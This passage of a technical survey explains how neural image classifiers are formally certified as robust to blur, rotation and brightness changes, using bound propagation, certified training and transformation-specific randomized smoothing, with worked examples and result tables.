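The results are correspondingly poor. With the smallest kernel, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed verified between 0% and 30% of images on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method and ran it on four sets of networks with kernel sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9. All 788 attempts failed. The verifier ran out of time in four and found a misclassified image inside the box in the other 784. A stronger verifier would not have helped in those 784 cases, because the property was false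 for the box, though not necessarily for any actual blur.

### Verified counts with parameterised kernels

Brückner and Lomuscio took three of their four sets of networks from past verification competitions. The first has three fully connected MNIST networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons. The second has three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with up to 6,756 activations, and the third is a small residual network trained on adversarial examples. They trained the fourth themselves, a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 with 11.7 million parameters, and paired it with 50 test images that it classified correctly. A strength of 0.6 means z ranges over [0, 0.6], so the proof also covers every weaker blur.

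The table gives the number of ResNet18 images, out of 50, with a proof.

| Kernel size | Box blur, strength 0.2 | Box blur, 0.6 | Box blur, 1.0 | Motion 0°, 1.0 | Motion 45°, 1.0 | Motion 90°, 1.0 | Motion 135°, 1.0 | Sharpen, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 43 | 32 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 | 46 |
| 5 | 46 | 35 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 | 43 |
| 7 | 46 | 38 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
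| 9 | 46 | 37 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 40 |

Under the largest box blur, 10 of 50 images still have a robustness proof. This blur is severe, since its nine-pixel kernel spans more than a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. The networks withstand sharpening much better, which Brückner and Lomuscio attribute to blur destroying information while sharpening emphasises texture and edges. The shares in the table are somewhat higher than the network's certified accuracy would be, because the network classified all 50 original images correctly.

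At strength 0.6, enlarging the box kernel beyond five pixels does no further harm, probably because the sharp original still contributes 40% of every pixel and the blurred copy mixed with it only gets smoother as the kernel grows. At full strength, the sharp original contributes nothing, and the count falls with every increase in kernel size.

All 6,000 checks on ResNet18 and all 5,400 on the MNIST networks finished within the time limit, each with either a proof or a specific z at which the network fails. This is unusual for a network the size of ResNet18 and was possible because the problem has a single input, which suits input splitting. On a short enough piece of the input range, few ReLUs change sign and the linear bounds become nearly exact. Kernel size and strength affected the outcome far more than network size did. Verification took roughly 75 to 300 seconds per image for ResNet18,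 depending on the setting, and about two seconds for the MNIST networks.

### Blur along different directions

The MNIST networks are much more sensitive to blur in some directions than in others. With the nine-entry kernel at full strength, 36 of 45 checks succeeded at 90 degrees, 26 at 0 degrees, 16 at 45 degrees and 13 at 135 degrees. Brückner and Lomuscio conclude that the networks are vulnerable along the diagonals.

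Part of that difference comes from the kernels themselves, because nine entries span 8 pixels from first to last along a row but 8√2, about 11.3, along a diagonal. It is fairer to compare the nine-entry kernels along the axes with the seven-entry diagonal kernels, which span about 8.5 pixels. The diagonal counts are then 30 at 45 degrees and 22 at 135 degrees, so blur at 45 degrees is no worse than blur at 0 degrees. Gaps remain between 0 and 90 degrees and between the two diagonals. The gap between the diagonals may arise because handwriting often leans to the right and blur at 135 degrees cuts across strokes that lean that way. Direction matters less on ResNet18, where the four counts for the nine-entry kernel lie between 17 and 21.

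Camera shake can blur an image in any direction, not just four. Testers who generate blurred images usually draw the angle at random from the full circle, as in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026). Proofs for 0 and 45 degrees don't cover 20 degrees, because the kernel for 20 degrees puts weight on different pixels.

### Training for blur

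Every failure in these experiments is a real failure of the network, so only a different network, not tighter bounds, could raise the counts. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) turns to training because motion blur from a shaking camera can make a vision model fail, which hinders the use of such models in critical applications.

Certified training minimises an upper bound, computed by bound propagation, on the worst loss over a set of images around each training image, rather than the loss on the training image alone. In most of this work, including *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the set is a norm ball. For a parameterised kernel, the set is the line of images from z = 0 to z = 1.

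How the bound treats z matters here as it did for brightness, where Henriksen and Lomuscio found that interval arithmetic gains nothing from the added layer. With blur, interval bounds are tighter than those of the neighbourhood method but still very loose. For the white line above, the exact pixel intervals are [0, 1/3], [1/3, 1] and [0, 1/3], which allow a sum anywhere from 1/3 to 5/3, although the true sum is always 1. A network trained on such bounds has to be robust to many images that no value of z produces.

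The case for certified training is also weaker for blur than for norm balls. After ordinary training, the bounds over a norm ball are too loose to decide many images, and certified training helps partly by making the network easier to verify. With one blur parameter, the verifier decided every case even for ordinary networks. Training on blurred copies of the images and then verifying the network might achieve much of the same gain with less computation. Any method said to do better should be compared with this baseline.

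### What a shaking camera produces

K(z) describes a camera that holds still for a share 1 − z of the exposure and sweeps evenly along the whole kernel for the rest, which produces a sharp picture with a faint smear over it. A milder shake normally looks different, because the camera moves a shorter distance. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) uses the standard formula, in which an even sweep of length L has a kernel of length L and height 1/L, so halving the sweep makes the kernel half as long and twice as high.

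For a three-entry kernel along a row, the two descriptions agree. Suppose the camera sweeps over L pixels at constant speed, with L between 1 and 3, and each displacement is rounded to the nearest whole pixel. The weights are then (L − 1)/(2L), 1/L and (L − 1)/(2L), which is K(z) for z = 3(L − 1)/(2L). The 42 proofs for ResNet18 at 0 degrees with the smallest kernel therefore cover every constant-speed sweep of up to three pixels in that direction.

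From five entries on, they part ways. An even sweep of three pixels, written as a five-entry kernel, is [0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0]. The line from the identity to the uniform five-entry kernel consists of

[z/5, z/5, 1 − 4z/5, z/5, z/5].

The outer entries are zero only at z = 0, where there is no blur, so no value of z gives the three-pixel sweep. The closest kernel in worst-case error is at z = 5/6, which gives [1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6]. Its centre weight is right, but half of the remaining weight is too far out. In a row of pixels 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, the three-pixel sweep leaves the middle pixel black, while this kernel raises it to 1/3. A certificate for the five-entry kernel therefore covers the unblurred image at z = 0 and the full five-pixel sweep at z = 1, but a three-pixel sweep could still change the label.

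The same theorem can be used to fix this, because B need not be the identity. One run of the verifier can cover the line from the identity to the three-entry kernel, the next can cover the line from the three-entry kernel to the five-entry kernel, and so on. A mixture of the three-entry and five-entry kernels is exactly the rounded kernel of an even sweep between three and five pixels long. Four runs, each with a single number as input, would then cover every even sweep of up to nine pixels along an axis. Brückner and Lomuscio start all their kernels from the identity and do not try this.

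Other mismatches come from the image rather than the kernel. Light adds up on the sensor before the camera converts it to the curved scale of image files, whereas the layer averages the stored values. If a pixel receives light from a white area for half the exposure and a black area for the other half, the camera stores about 0.73, while convolution gives 0.5. Light sources too bright for the scale, such as headlamps, leave even brighter streaks. At the edges of a 32-pixel image, a 9×9 kernel reaches outside the frame for 44% of the image's pixels. Their blurred values depend on the padding the software adds, whereas a real camera would record light from the scene outside the frame.

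Using a single kernel for the whole image is a simplification. When a camera slides sideways, an object 5 metres away smears twice as far as one at 10 metres. When the camera rolls about its viewing axis, the centre stays sharp and the corners blur. *Blur2seq* (2025) estimates the camera's path during the exposure and describes the blur from camera shake through a sequence of homographies, which map one view of a flat surface to another. *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* simulates shake by mixing 25 kernels of 33 by 33 pixels, with weights that vary across the image. Sometimes the camera is still and only an object moves. *BOCCHI* (Chen, 2026) provides 633 real photographs with such local motion blur, taken with five cameras and marked pixel by pixel.

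The linear construction still works for uneven blur. For a single known camera path and scene depth, the fully blurred picture is a fixed image, and an added layer can represent the line from the sharp image to it. But a robot's camera path and scene depth are not known in advance. Covering a range of them takes more parameters, and cutting each of m parameters into n pieces gives nᵐ pieces to check, so the exhaustive splitting that settled every case with one parameter soon requires too much computation.

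## Rotation: bounds on each pixel as the angle varies

Rotation moves an image along a curve in pixel space, whereas varying the strength of a blur moves it along a straight line. To cover every angle in a range, a proof must either reduce this curve to finitely many images or enclose it in a simpler set.

### Checking every distinct image

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, reduced the curve to finitely many images. Their tool, VeriVis, rotates an image by moving each pixel to its new position and rounding that position to the nearest grid point, without interpolating pixel values. As the angle grows, a pixel's exact position follows a circle around the image centre, and its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The rotated image therefore stays the same until some pixel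 reaches its next crossing. VeriVis computes every crossing angle in the range and runs the network once for each. If the label never changes, this proves without approximation that the network is robust over the whole range.

The check uses only the network's output, so it works for any architecture. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, it needs at most 95,496 angles for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for one of 299 by 299. The count grows roughly with the cube of the side length, since a larger image has more pixels and the outer ones move further. Checking VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, took 714.5 seconds per image. Across ten test images, the network's label changed at an average of 25,308 angles per image, about a quarter of the maximum. Pei and colleagues also tested commercial image-recognition services but left out rotation because of the cost. At $0.001 per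 query, checking one image could have cost about $95.

Image software usually interpolates, because rounding positions gives jagged edges. Interpolation makes the number of distinct images infinite, so Balunović and colleagues rule out enumeration. Rounding the interpolated values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file would make the number finite again. But a pixel that goes from black to white would then pass through every level, whereas in VeriVis it jumps once, so the number of network runs could grow by a factor of up to 255.

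### A line under the curve

DeepG, a system by Balunović and colleagues, encloses each pixel's curve between two lines. Earlier methods bounded each operation in the computation of a rotated pixel separately, which added slack at every step. DeepG treats the whole computation, from the angle to the pixel value, as one function g(θ). It finds the lower line in four steps.

1. It draws some angles at random from the range and computes g at each.
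2. A linear-programming solver finds the line aθ + b that lies on or below all these samples with the smallest average gap.
3. Between samples, the gap r(θ) = g(θ) − aθ − b may be negative, which would make the line unsound. DeepG bounds the derivative of r by interval arithmetic, which gives a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast r can change.
4. It cuts the range into pieces. On a piece with centre c and width w, r cannot fall below r(c) − Lw/2. If the smallest of these limits is negative, the line moves down by that amount.

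The same procedure with the inequalities reversed gives the upper line. The first two steps affect only how tight the bounds are, and the other two make them sound.

Take a pixel with the value g(θ) = θ² for θ between 0 and 1, and samples at 0.5 and 1. The best line under the samples passes through both of them and is 1.5θ − 0.5. The gap is

r(θ) = θ² − 1.5θ + 0.5 = (θ − 0.5)(θ − 1).

It is negative between the samples and lowest at θ = 0.75, where it equals −0.0625. The line therefore has to come down by 0.0625. For a real pixel, the minimum is hard to find exactly, so DeepG relies on the Lipschitz constant. The derivative of r is 2θ − 1.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so L = 1.5. With ten equal pieces, no point is more than 0.05 from the centre of its piece, and the safety margin is 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. One of the centres is 0.75, so the shift is

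0.0625 + 0.075 = 0.1375,

more than twice what is needed. A hundred pieces reduce the margin to 0.0075 and the shift to about 0.070.

Computing a separate constant for each piece works even better. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the derivative stays within 0.1 of zero, so the margin there is 0.005. With ten pieces, the shift is then 0.0675. DeepG uses such local constants and keeps subdividing the piece with the lowest limit until the remaining error is below a chosen tolerance.

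Balunović and colleagues also follow one pixel of a real digit. Its value falls from 0.98 to 0.44 over five angles between 0 and π/4. For a lower bound, the solver returns the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which is invalid because at φ = 0 it is above 1, the value of pure white. The search finds that the line is up to 0.08 too high, with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers it by 0.1 to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

The verifier DeepPoly then propagates the lines for all pixels through the network. Bounding the whole computation at once, as DeepG does, certified many more images. For MNIST digits shifted by up to a quarter of a pixel, interval bounds certified none of the images, linear bounds built up one operation at a time certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, interval bounds certified 28.4% and DeepG certified 87.8%.

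These percentages count only images that the network classifies correctly. In the CIFAR-10 test, 87.8% means 65 of the 74 correctly classified images in a sample of 100. Random trials found a rotation that changed the label for another eight (10.8%). That left one image undecided, so better bounds could certify at most one more, and any further gain would require a more robust network. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG also certified 87.8%, but random trials found no failures, so loose bounds may explain the whole shortfall.

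Training also affects how many images can be certified. On MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 12% for a network with ordinary training and 46.5% when the training data included shifted copies. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised the figure to 77%. According to Balunović and colleagues, the enclosure around the rotated or shifted images resembles noise in the pixel values, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

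DeepG also worked on a residual network with 312,000 neurons. For rotations of up to 2 degrees on CIFAR-10, it certified 91.1% of the images, compared with 1.3% for intervals. Verification took 528 seconds per image, and computing the pixel bounds took only a small part of that time.

### Two lines or narrower slices

A straight line fits a sharply bending curve badly. Batten, Zheng and colleagues, in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines on each side. The lower bound at each angle is the highest of q lines and the upper bound is the lowest of q others:

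max(a₁θ + b₁, …, a_qθ + b_q) ≤ g(θ) ≤ min(c₁θ + d₁, …, c_qθ + d_q).

Their experiments use two lines for the lower bound and two for the upper. For θ² on [0, 1], the best single lower line is θ − 0.25, with an average gap of about 0.083. Taking the larger of 0.5θ − 0.0625 and 1.5θ − 0.5625 at each point reduces the gap to about 0.021. A second line does not improve the upper bound here, because the smaller of two lines can only bend downwards and θ² bends upwards. The tightest upper bound is the straight line θ, which joins the curve's ends.

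Splitting the range of angles into slices tightens both the upper and lower bounds. On a slice of width h, θ² lies below the line joining the curve's endpoints and above the parallel tangent at the midpoint. These two lines are h²/4 apart, so halving the slice width reduces the gap to a quarter. Batten and colleagues prefer extra lines because splitting requires a separate verifier run for each slice, which is slow when each run uses an exact solver.

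In their results, a second line on each side helped most when a single enclosure covered the whole range of angles. With one enclosure for rotations of up to 10 degrees and a limit of 30 minutes per image, they verified a convolutional MNIST network on 48% of 50 images using two lines on each side and 20% using one. On another MNIST network, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and the range cut into ten slices, two lines gave 92.9% and one gave 90.8%. The difference was small because a short stretch of the curve is already nearly straight. DeepG had certified 87.8% on this benchmark with a weaker verifier. For a combined rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, two lines gave 66.0% and one gave 65.0%, against 54.2% for DeepG, so nearly all of that gain came from the verifier.

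### Intervals and certified training

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel et al., 2022) uses a very large number of narrow slices. Its fast geometric verifier, FGV, bounds each pixel with an interval instead of sloped lines, which loses a lot of precision. On the slice from 0.9 to 1, the interval for θ² is [0.81, 1], which is 0.19 wide, while the two parallel lines for the same slice are only 0.0025 apart. An interval's width also shrinks only in proportion to the slice's width, so intervals need slices about 80 times as narrow to match the lines' precision.

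FGV compensates with speed. The interpolation weights depend on the range of angles and the size of the image but not on its contents, so FGV computes them once for each slice and reuses them for every image. Usually more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the rest. A graphics processor can handle all the pixels in parallel. On MNIST, certifying one image for rotations of up to 30 degrees took 0.00045 seconds.

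This is fast enough to run the verifier inside the training loop. Including every slice in the loss would still take too long, so certified geometric training draws a random angle θ for each batch of images and uses only a small slice around it. The loss is

κ · (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss over [θ − ν, θ + ν]),

where ν is half the width of the slice and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to ordinary accuracy. Interval bounds supply the worst-case term. Over many batches, the random slices cover the whole range.

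Yang and colleagues tested their method on full test sets of 10,000 images, whereas DeepG's tests used 100. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, their network had 99.1% accuracy and 94.2% certified accuracy. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, it had 80.5% accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy. A network with the same architecture but DeepG's training had 71.2% accuracy, and DeepG certified 65 of 100 images. Certified training therefore gave a more accurate network, with about the same share of images certified.

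The method also works for networks that output a number. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a steering angle from road images and certified it for rotations of up to 2 degrees. The certified range of steering angles was 180 degrees wide with ordinary training, which covers every possible output, and 5.43 degrees wide with certified training. Certified training also reduced the average steering error from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. Yang and colleagues call this improvement surprising, but dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced the error to 4.85 degrees. The certified range with dropout was still 178 degrees wide.

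### Where interval bounds stall

On networks without such training, FGV certifies far less, and narrower slices eventually stop helping. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, ran it on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network for rotations of up to 10 degrees. It certified 6% of the images with slices of 0.002 degrees, 19% with slices of 0.0002 degrees, and 23% with slices of 0.00002 degrees. Making the slices ten times narrower again left the figure at 23% but increased the time per image from 44 to 443 seconds. Linear bounds certified 65% of the same images with slices of a full degree.

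Cohen and colleagues attribute the low share to loose bounds, and intervals loosen them further inside the network. As with brightness, intervals treat pixels as varying independently when they actually change together, so the intervals widen from layer to layer in proportion to the absolute size of the weights. If the widths grew tenfold at each of this network's five layers, a pixel interval of 0.00001 would become a score interval of 1, which is too wide to confirm many classes' lead.

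Certified training prevents most of this growth because wide intervals raise the loss. With the same slices of 0.0002 degrees, FGV certified 63.2% of images on the network trained this way and 19% on DeepG's network. The two networks have the same architecture and the pixel bounds come from the same method, so the difference must come almost entirely from the weights.

This explains why the share is low but does not fully explain why it stops rising. In exact arithmetic, making a slice a tenth as wide makes the intervals throughout the network about a tenth as wide, so narrow enough slices would certify every image for which the correct class leads by some fixed margin at all angles. Rounding may prevent this. In single precision, the usual format on graphics processors, a coordinate of 15 pixels has a resolution of about a millionth of a pixel, and rotating the image by 0.000002 degrees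 moves that point by only half that distance. But rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on MNIST the share levels off at 70% with slices more than a hundred times as wide.

### Formulas in place of a solver

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps DeepG's linear bounds but computes them with formulas that suit a graphics processor. DeepG runs a linear-programming solver for every pixel and searches for the shift one subdivision at a time. Neither step makes good use of a graphics processor's ability to perform thousands of identical calculations at once.

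The best line under the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample in turn as the point of contact. Samples to the right of that point set upper limits on the slope, and samples to the left set lower limits. For a given point of contact, the average gap depends on the slope only through the mean of the sampled angles, so the largest allowed slope is best if the mean lies to the right of the point, and the smallest is best if it lies to the left. Super-DeepG does this for all pixels in parallel and keeps the line with the smallest average gap for each.

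For the shift, it cuts the range into N equal pieces and computes the gap at all their centres together. The error stays within a tolerance ε if

N ≥ L · (width of the range) / (2ε).

In the θ² example, a tolerance of 0.0075 requires 1.5/0.015 = 100 pieces. DeepG may need fewer because it subdivides only where necessary, but it needs each result before it can choose the next piece. The Lipschitz constants come from code that Batten and colleagues wrote. The bounds form an added layer in front of the network, and CROWN propagates them to the output.

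The table compares the methods on rotation, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. None of the networks had certified training for rotation.

| Dataset, range and accuracy | Method | Width of slice | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30°, 98% | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 s |
| MNIST, ±30°, 98% | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, ±30°, 98% | FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 s |
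| CIFAR-10, ±10°, 74% | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, 74% | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, 74% | FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 s |
| TinyImageNet, ±5°, 59% | Super-DeepG | 0.02° | 18% | 3.73 s |
| TinyImageNet, ±5°, 59% | FGV | 0.0002° | 10% | about 10 s |

On MNIST, every correctly classified image has a certificate. Super-DeepG matches DeepG's certified share on both smaller datasets, and sampling only ten angles per slice cuts its time on CIFAR-10 to 1.90 seconds without lowering that share. The speedup is partly due to hardware, since DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor. DeepG was also unusually slow in this comparison. Yang and colleagues timed it at 78 seconds per image for the same CIFAR-10 range and certified share. By that timing, Super-DeepG is about 10 times as fast as DeepG, or 41 times with ten samples,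 compared with 315 times in the table.

DeepG could not handle TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Of the 59 images that the network classifies correctly, 41 have no certificate for rotations of up to 5 degrees, and the results do not show how many of those the network would misclassify at some angle in that range. FGV ran out of memory with narrower slices. FGV did much better on other transformations of the same images, certifying 47% for shearing and 35% for scaling, each one percentage point below Super-DeepG. How badly intervals perform therefore depends on the transformation as well as the network.

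Splitting the angle range was also more effective than adding lines. With 6-degree slices on MNIST, the two-line method certified 91% of the images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1-degree slices, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.40 seconds, compared with a published time of 28.3 seconds for the two-line method. Splitting requires more verifier runs, but this is much less of a drawback when a graphics processor can handle the slices quickly.

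All these certificates cover images that software has rotated about their centre. Rotating a square image leaves its corners without source pixels, and DeepG and FGV fill those corners with black. The black area is about 7% of the frame at 10 degrees and about 15% at 30 degrees. This makes no difference on MNIST, where the background is already black. In a photograph taken with the camera rolled by 10 degrees, the corners would show more of the scene, and the certificate does not cover that image.

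### More than one parameter

Covering 60 degrees of rotation takes 60 slices of one degree. With two parameters, the slices become boxes, and the number of boxes is the number of slices for one parameter times the number for the other. To certify MNIST digits shifted by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, Cohen and colleagues cut the range in each direction into ten parts. Checking the resulting 100 boxes took 1.34 seconds per image, and 98% of the images received a certificate.

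A camera pose has six parameters. Cutting each into 60 parts gives 60⁶, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁰, boxes. At the speed of the MNIST rotation test, about 0.007 seconds per slice, one image would take about ten years. Bounding the pixels within a single box also becomes harder, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At 250 points per parameter, two parameters need 62,500 points and six need 2.4 × 10¹⁴. Larger boxes reduce the number of boxes but loosen the bounds. When Balunović and colleagues combined small changes of scale, rotation, contrast and brightness on MNIST, DeepG certified only 34% of the images, although random trials found no failures. Durand and colleagues extended Lipschitz bounds on pixels to perspective views, but methods for these views still have to keep the number of parameters small or find tighter bounds.

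Some methods search the transformation's parameter space directly instead of bounding each pixel. They run the network at selected points in that space and use the results to estimate the correct class's smallest lead over the other classes. The GeoRobust algorithm, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), divides the space into ever smaller boxes and runs the network at their centres. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, search along a single curve through the space, which reduces a search over several parameters to a search over one. These methods can handle large ImageNet networks because they don't propagate bounds through the layers.

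The guarantee is weaker because the limit on how fast the lead can change is itself an estimate. Such an estimate can fail, as in the θ² example, where the gap under the line is zero at both samples. Someone who estimated the gap's rate of change from those two values would get zero and accept an unsound line. In their review of related work, Cohen and colleagues list the method of Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio as unsound. Randomized smoothing can also certify robustness to rotation, with a probabilistic guarantee.

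### Point clouds

Laser scanners record a scene as a list of points in space, and rotating such a point cloud requires no interpolation. A point (x, y, z) that turns by θ about the vertical axis moves to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z). *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called 3DCertify. Because the coordinates are smooth functions of the angle, 3DCertify can replace each coordinate's curve with its tangent at the middle of the slice and bound the error through the second derivative. For a point at distance 1 from the axis and a slice of 2 degrees, the error is less than 0.0002. Using such slices, 3DCertify certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees either way about the vertical axis. For rotations of up to 5 degrees about each of three axes, it certified 58.7%, using 125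 boxes per object. The objects were computer models with 64 points each, and real laser scans, with up to 300,000 points, were used only to test how quickly the bounds could be computed. Larger clouds are harder to certify because the network, PointNet, takes a maximum over all points, and the bounds on that maximum loosen as points are added. For rotations of up to 3 degrees without splitting, the certified share fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. 3DCertify also rotates a fixed set of points, whereas turning a real object in front of a scanner hides some surfaces and exposes others.

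## Gaussian blur and brightness: voting over random transformations

Randomized smoothing with pixel noise certifies balls that are too small for most lighting changes. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 0.4 shifts each of its 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) by that amount, an ℓ2 distance of about 155. The largest radius in the 2019 results was 3. Transformation-specific smoothing, introduced in *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), keeps the vote but replaces the pixel noise by brightening or blurring each copy of the image by a random amount before the network labels it. The certificate then covers a range of the transformation parameter instead of a pixel distance, so it measures this brightness shift as 0.4 rather than 155.

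### Transformations that compose

The method requires two successive applications of a transformation to have the same effect as one application with a combined parameter. Suppose someone brightens a photograph by β, and the classifier then brightens copies of the result by random amounts ε. The network receives copies of the original photograph brightened by β + ε. The alteration therefore only shifts the distribution of the random parameter, so the votes on the original limit how much the votes on the altered version can differ.

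Li and colleagues call a transformation φ resolvable if

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

where γ depends only on α and β. If γ = α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is additive as long as pixel values are not clipped, because darkening an image cannot restore detail that an earlier brightening clipped away. Shifts by whole pixels are additive if the software fills the gap at the edge with a mirror image. Rotation is not resolvable, since interpolation makes two turns of 15 degrees differ slightly from one turn of 30 degrees.

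Gaussian blur convolves the image with a bell-shaped kernel proportional to exp(−k²/(2α)), where k is the distance from the centre and α is the variance in squared pixels. Applying two blurs in sequence adds their variances, so a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 pixels equals a single blur of 5 pixels. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. The kernel becomes exp(−2π²αω²) at frequency ω, and multiplying two such functions adds their values of α.

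That proof treats the image as continuous. On a pixel grid, the rule is very accurate for variances of 1 or more but rough for slight blurs. For example, with kernels sampled at the pixel centres along one axis, two blurs of variance 0.25 leave a pixel with 64% of its own value, while one blur of variance 0.5 leaves 56%.

### The certificate for brightness

Let the random offset ε follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a given photograph, suppose the network returns label A with probability at least pA and any other label with probability at most pB. If someone first brightens the photograph by β, the total offset follows the same bell curve, now centred on β. The new density divided by the old one at offset z is

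exp((βz − β²/2)/σ²),

which increases with z when β is positive. Large positive offsets have become more likely and negative ones less likely.

The shares alone do not reveal which offsets produce label A, so the proof assumes the least favourable arrangement. Label A then wins at exactly those offsets that lose the most probability, which are all the offsets below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. After the shift, A still has a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − β/σ). The runner-up does best if it wins at the largest offsets, and its share is then at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + β/σ). Label A stays ahead if

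|β| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.3, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the limit is 0.15 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.49. At a shift of 0.3, A's share is at least 74% and the runner-up's is at most 26%.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the same formula for pixel noise and proved that the two shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. The least favourable arrangement is also quite natural for brightness, occurring for example when a network recognises a traffic sign until the image becomes too bright and then switches to another label.

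### The certificate for Gaussian blur

Normally distributed parameters don't suit blur, because the amount of blur cannot be negative. Li and colleagues instead draw the blur's variance from an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λz) for z ≥ 0 and mean 1/λ. If someone first blurs the photograph by α, the density of the total blur becomes λe^(−λ(z − α)) for z ≥ α and zero for z < α. The ratio of the shifted density to the original is therefore 0 for z < α and e^(λα) for z ≥ α.

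In the worst case, label A won everywhere between 0 and α and loses all of those votes. That stretch had a probability of 1 − e^(−λα). The rest of A's share grows by the factor e^(λα), so its new share is at least

e^(λα)(pA − 1 + e^(−λα)) = 1 − e^(λα)(1 − pA).

The runner-up does best if it had no votes in the lost stretch, and its new share is then e^(λα)pB. Label A stays ahead if e^(λα)(1 − pA + pB) is less than 1, which gives

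α < −(1/λ) ln(1 − pA + pB).

With λ = 0.25 and the same votes as before, the limit is 4 × 2.303, or about 9.2. This is a variance, so it corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels.

Other distributions on the non-negative numbers also work but certify a smaller range than the exponential distribution. For these votes and random parameters with a variance of 1, the limit is 2.30 for the exponential distribution, 2.13 for a normal distribution folded at zero and 1.56 for a uniform one. The exponential distribution also had the highest average certified radius in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

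Stronger random blur lowers the share of votes needed for a certificate but also makes the copies harder to recognise. The table shows this for ImageNet and blurs of variance up to 36. The required share comes from the formula with pB = 1 − pA.

| Mean variance of the random blur | Share of votes required | Accuracy of the vote on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
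| 10 | 98.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

### Estimating the shares

*Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the standard procedure, introduced by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, for estimating pA from a sample. The procedure selects the label using a small batch of random copies, then estimates that label's share using a fresh, larger batch. Using one batch for both would overestimate the share of a label that had won by luck. The procedure then uses the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no samples, to find a lower limit on pA, and sets pB to 1 − pA. It abstains if the lower limit is not above one half.

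Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and an error probability of 0.1%. If 95.5% of the copies agree, the lower limit is about 95.3%, compared with about 93% for 1,000 copies. Even a unanimous vote can only establish a lower limit of 99.31% with 1,000 copies and 99.993% with 100,000. Certifying shifts of up to 100 pixels with random shifts of standard deviation 20 requires a lead of five standard deviations, or fewer than one dissenting vote in three million. No network could be certified at that level with 100,000 copies, and Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0.0%. With a standard deviation of 30, certified accuracy was 50.0%.

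The error probability applies to each image separately. Across 500 test images, the expected number of unjustified certificates is at most 0.5, but the probability of at least one can be as high as 39%.

A deployed system with a valid certificate may also return no label for some images in the certified range. The certificate guarantees that the exact majority stays the same, but the system takes a new, finite vote on each image it receives. Near the end of the range, that vote may be close to a tie, in which case the prediction procedure restated in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) abstains.

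Every random copy must count towards the total, including those on which the network has low confidence. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual formula for the certified radius can fail if such copies are discarded. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest agree, the winning label has only 9% of all the draws. The share of copies that survive the filter can also change with the input, which the formula doesn't account for. In their one-parameter example with σ = 1, a filter keeps only copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 90%. The winning label has 57.6% of the surviving votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, yet the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Dividing by the total number of copies instead gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

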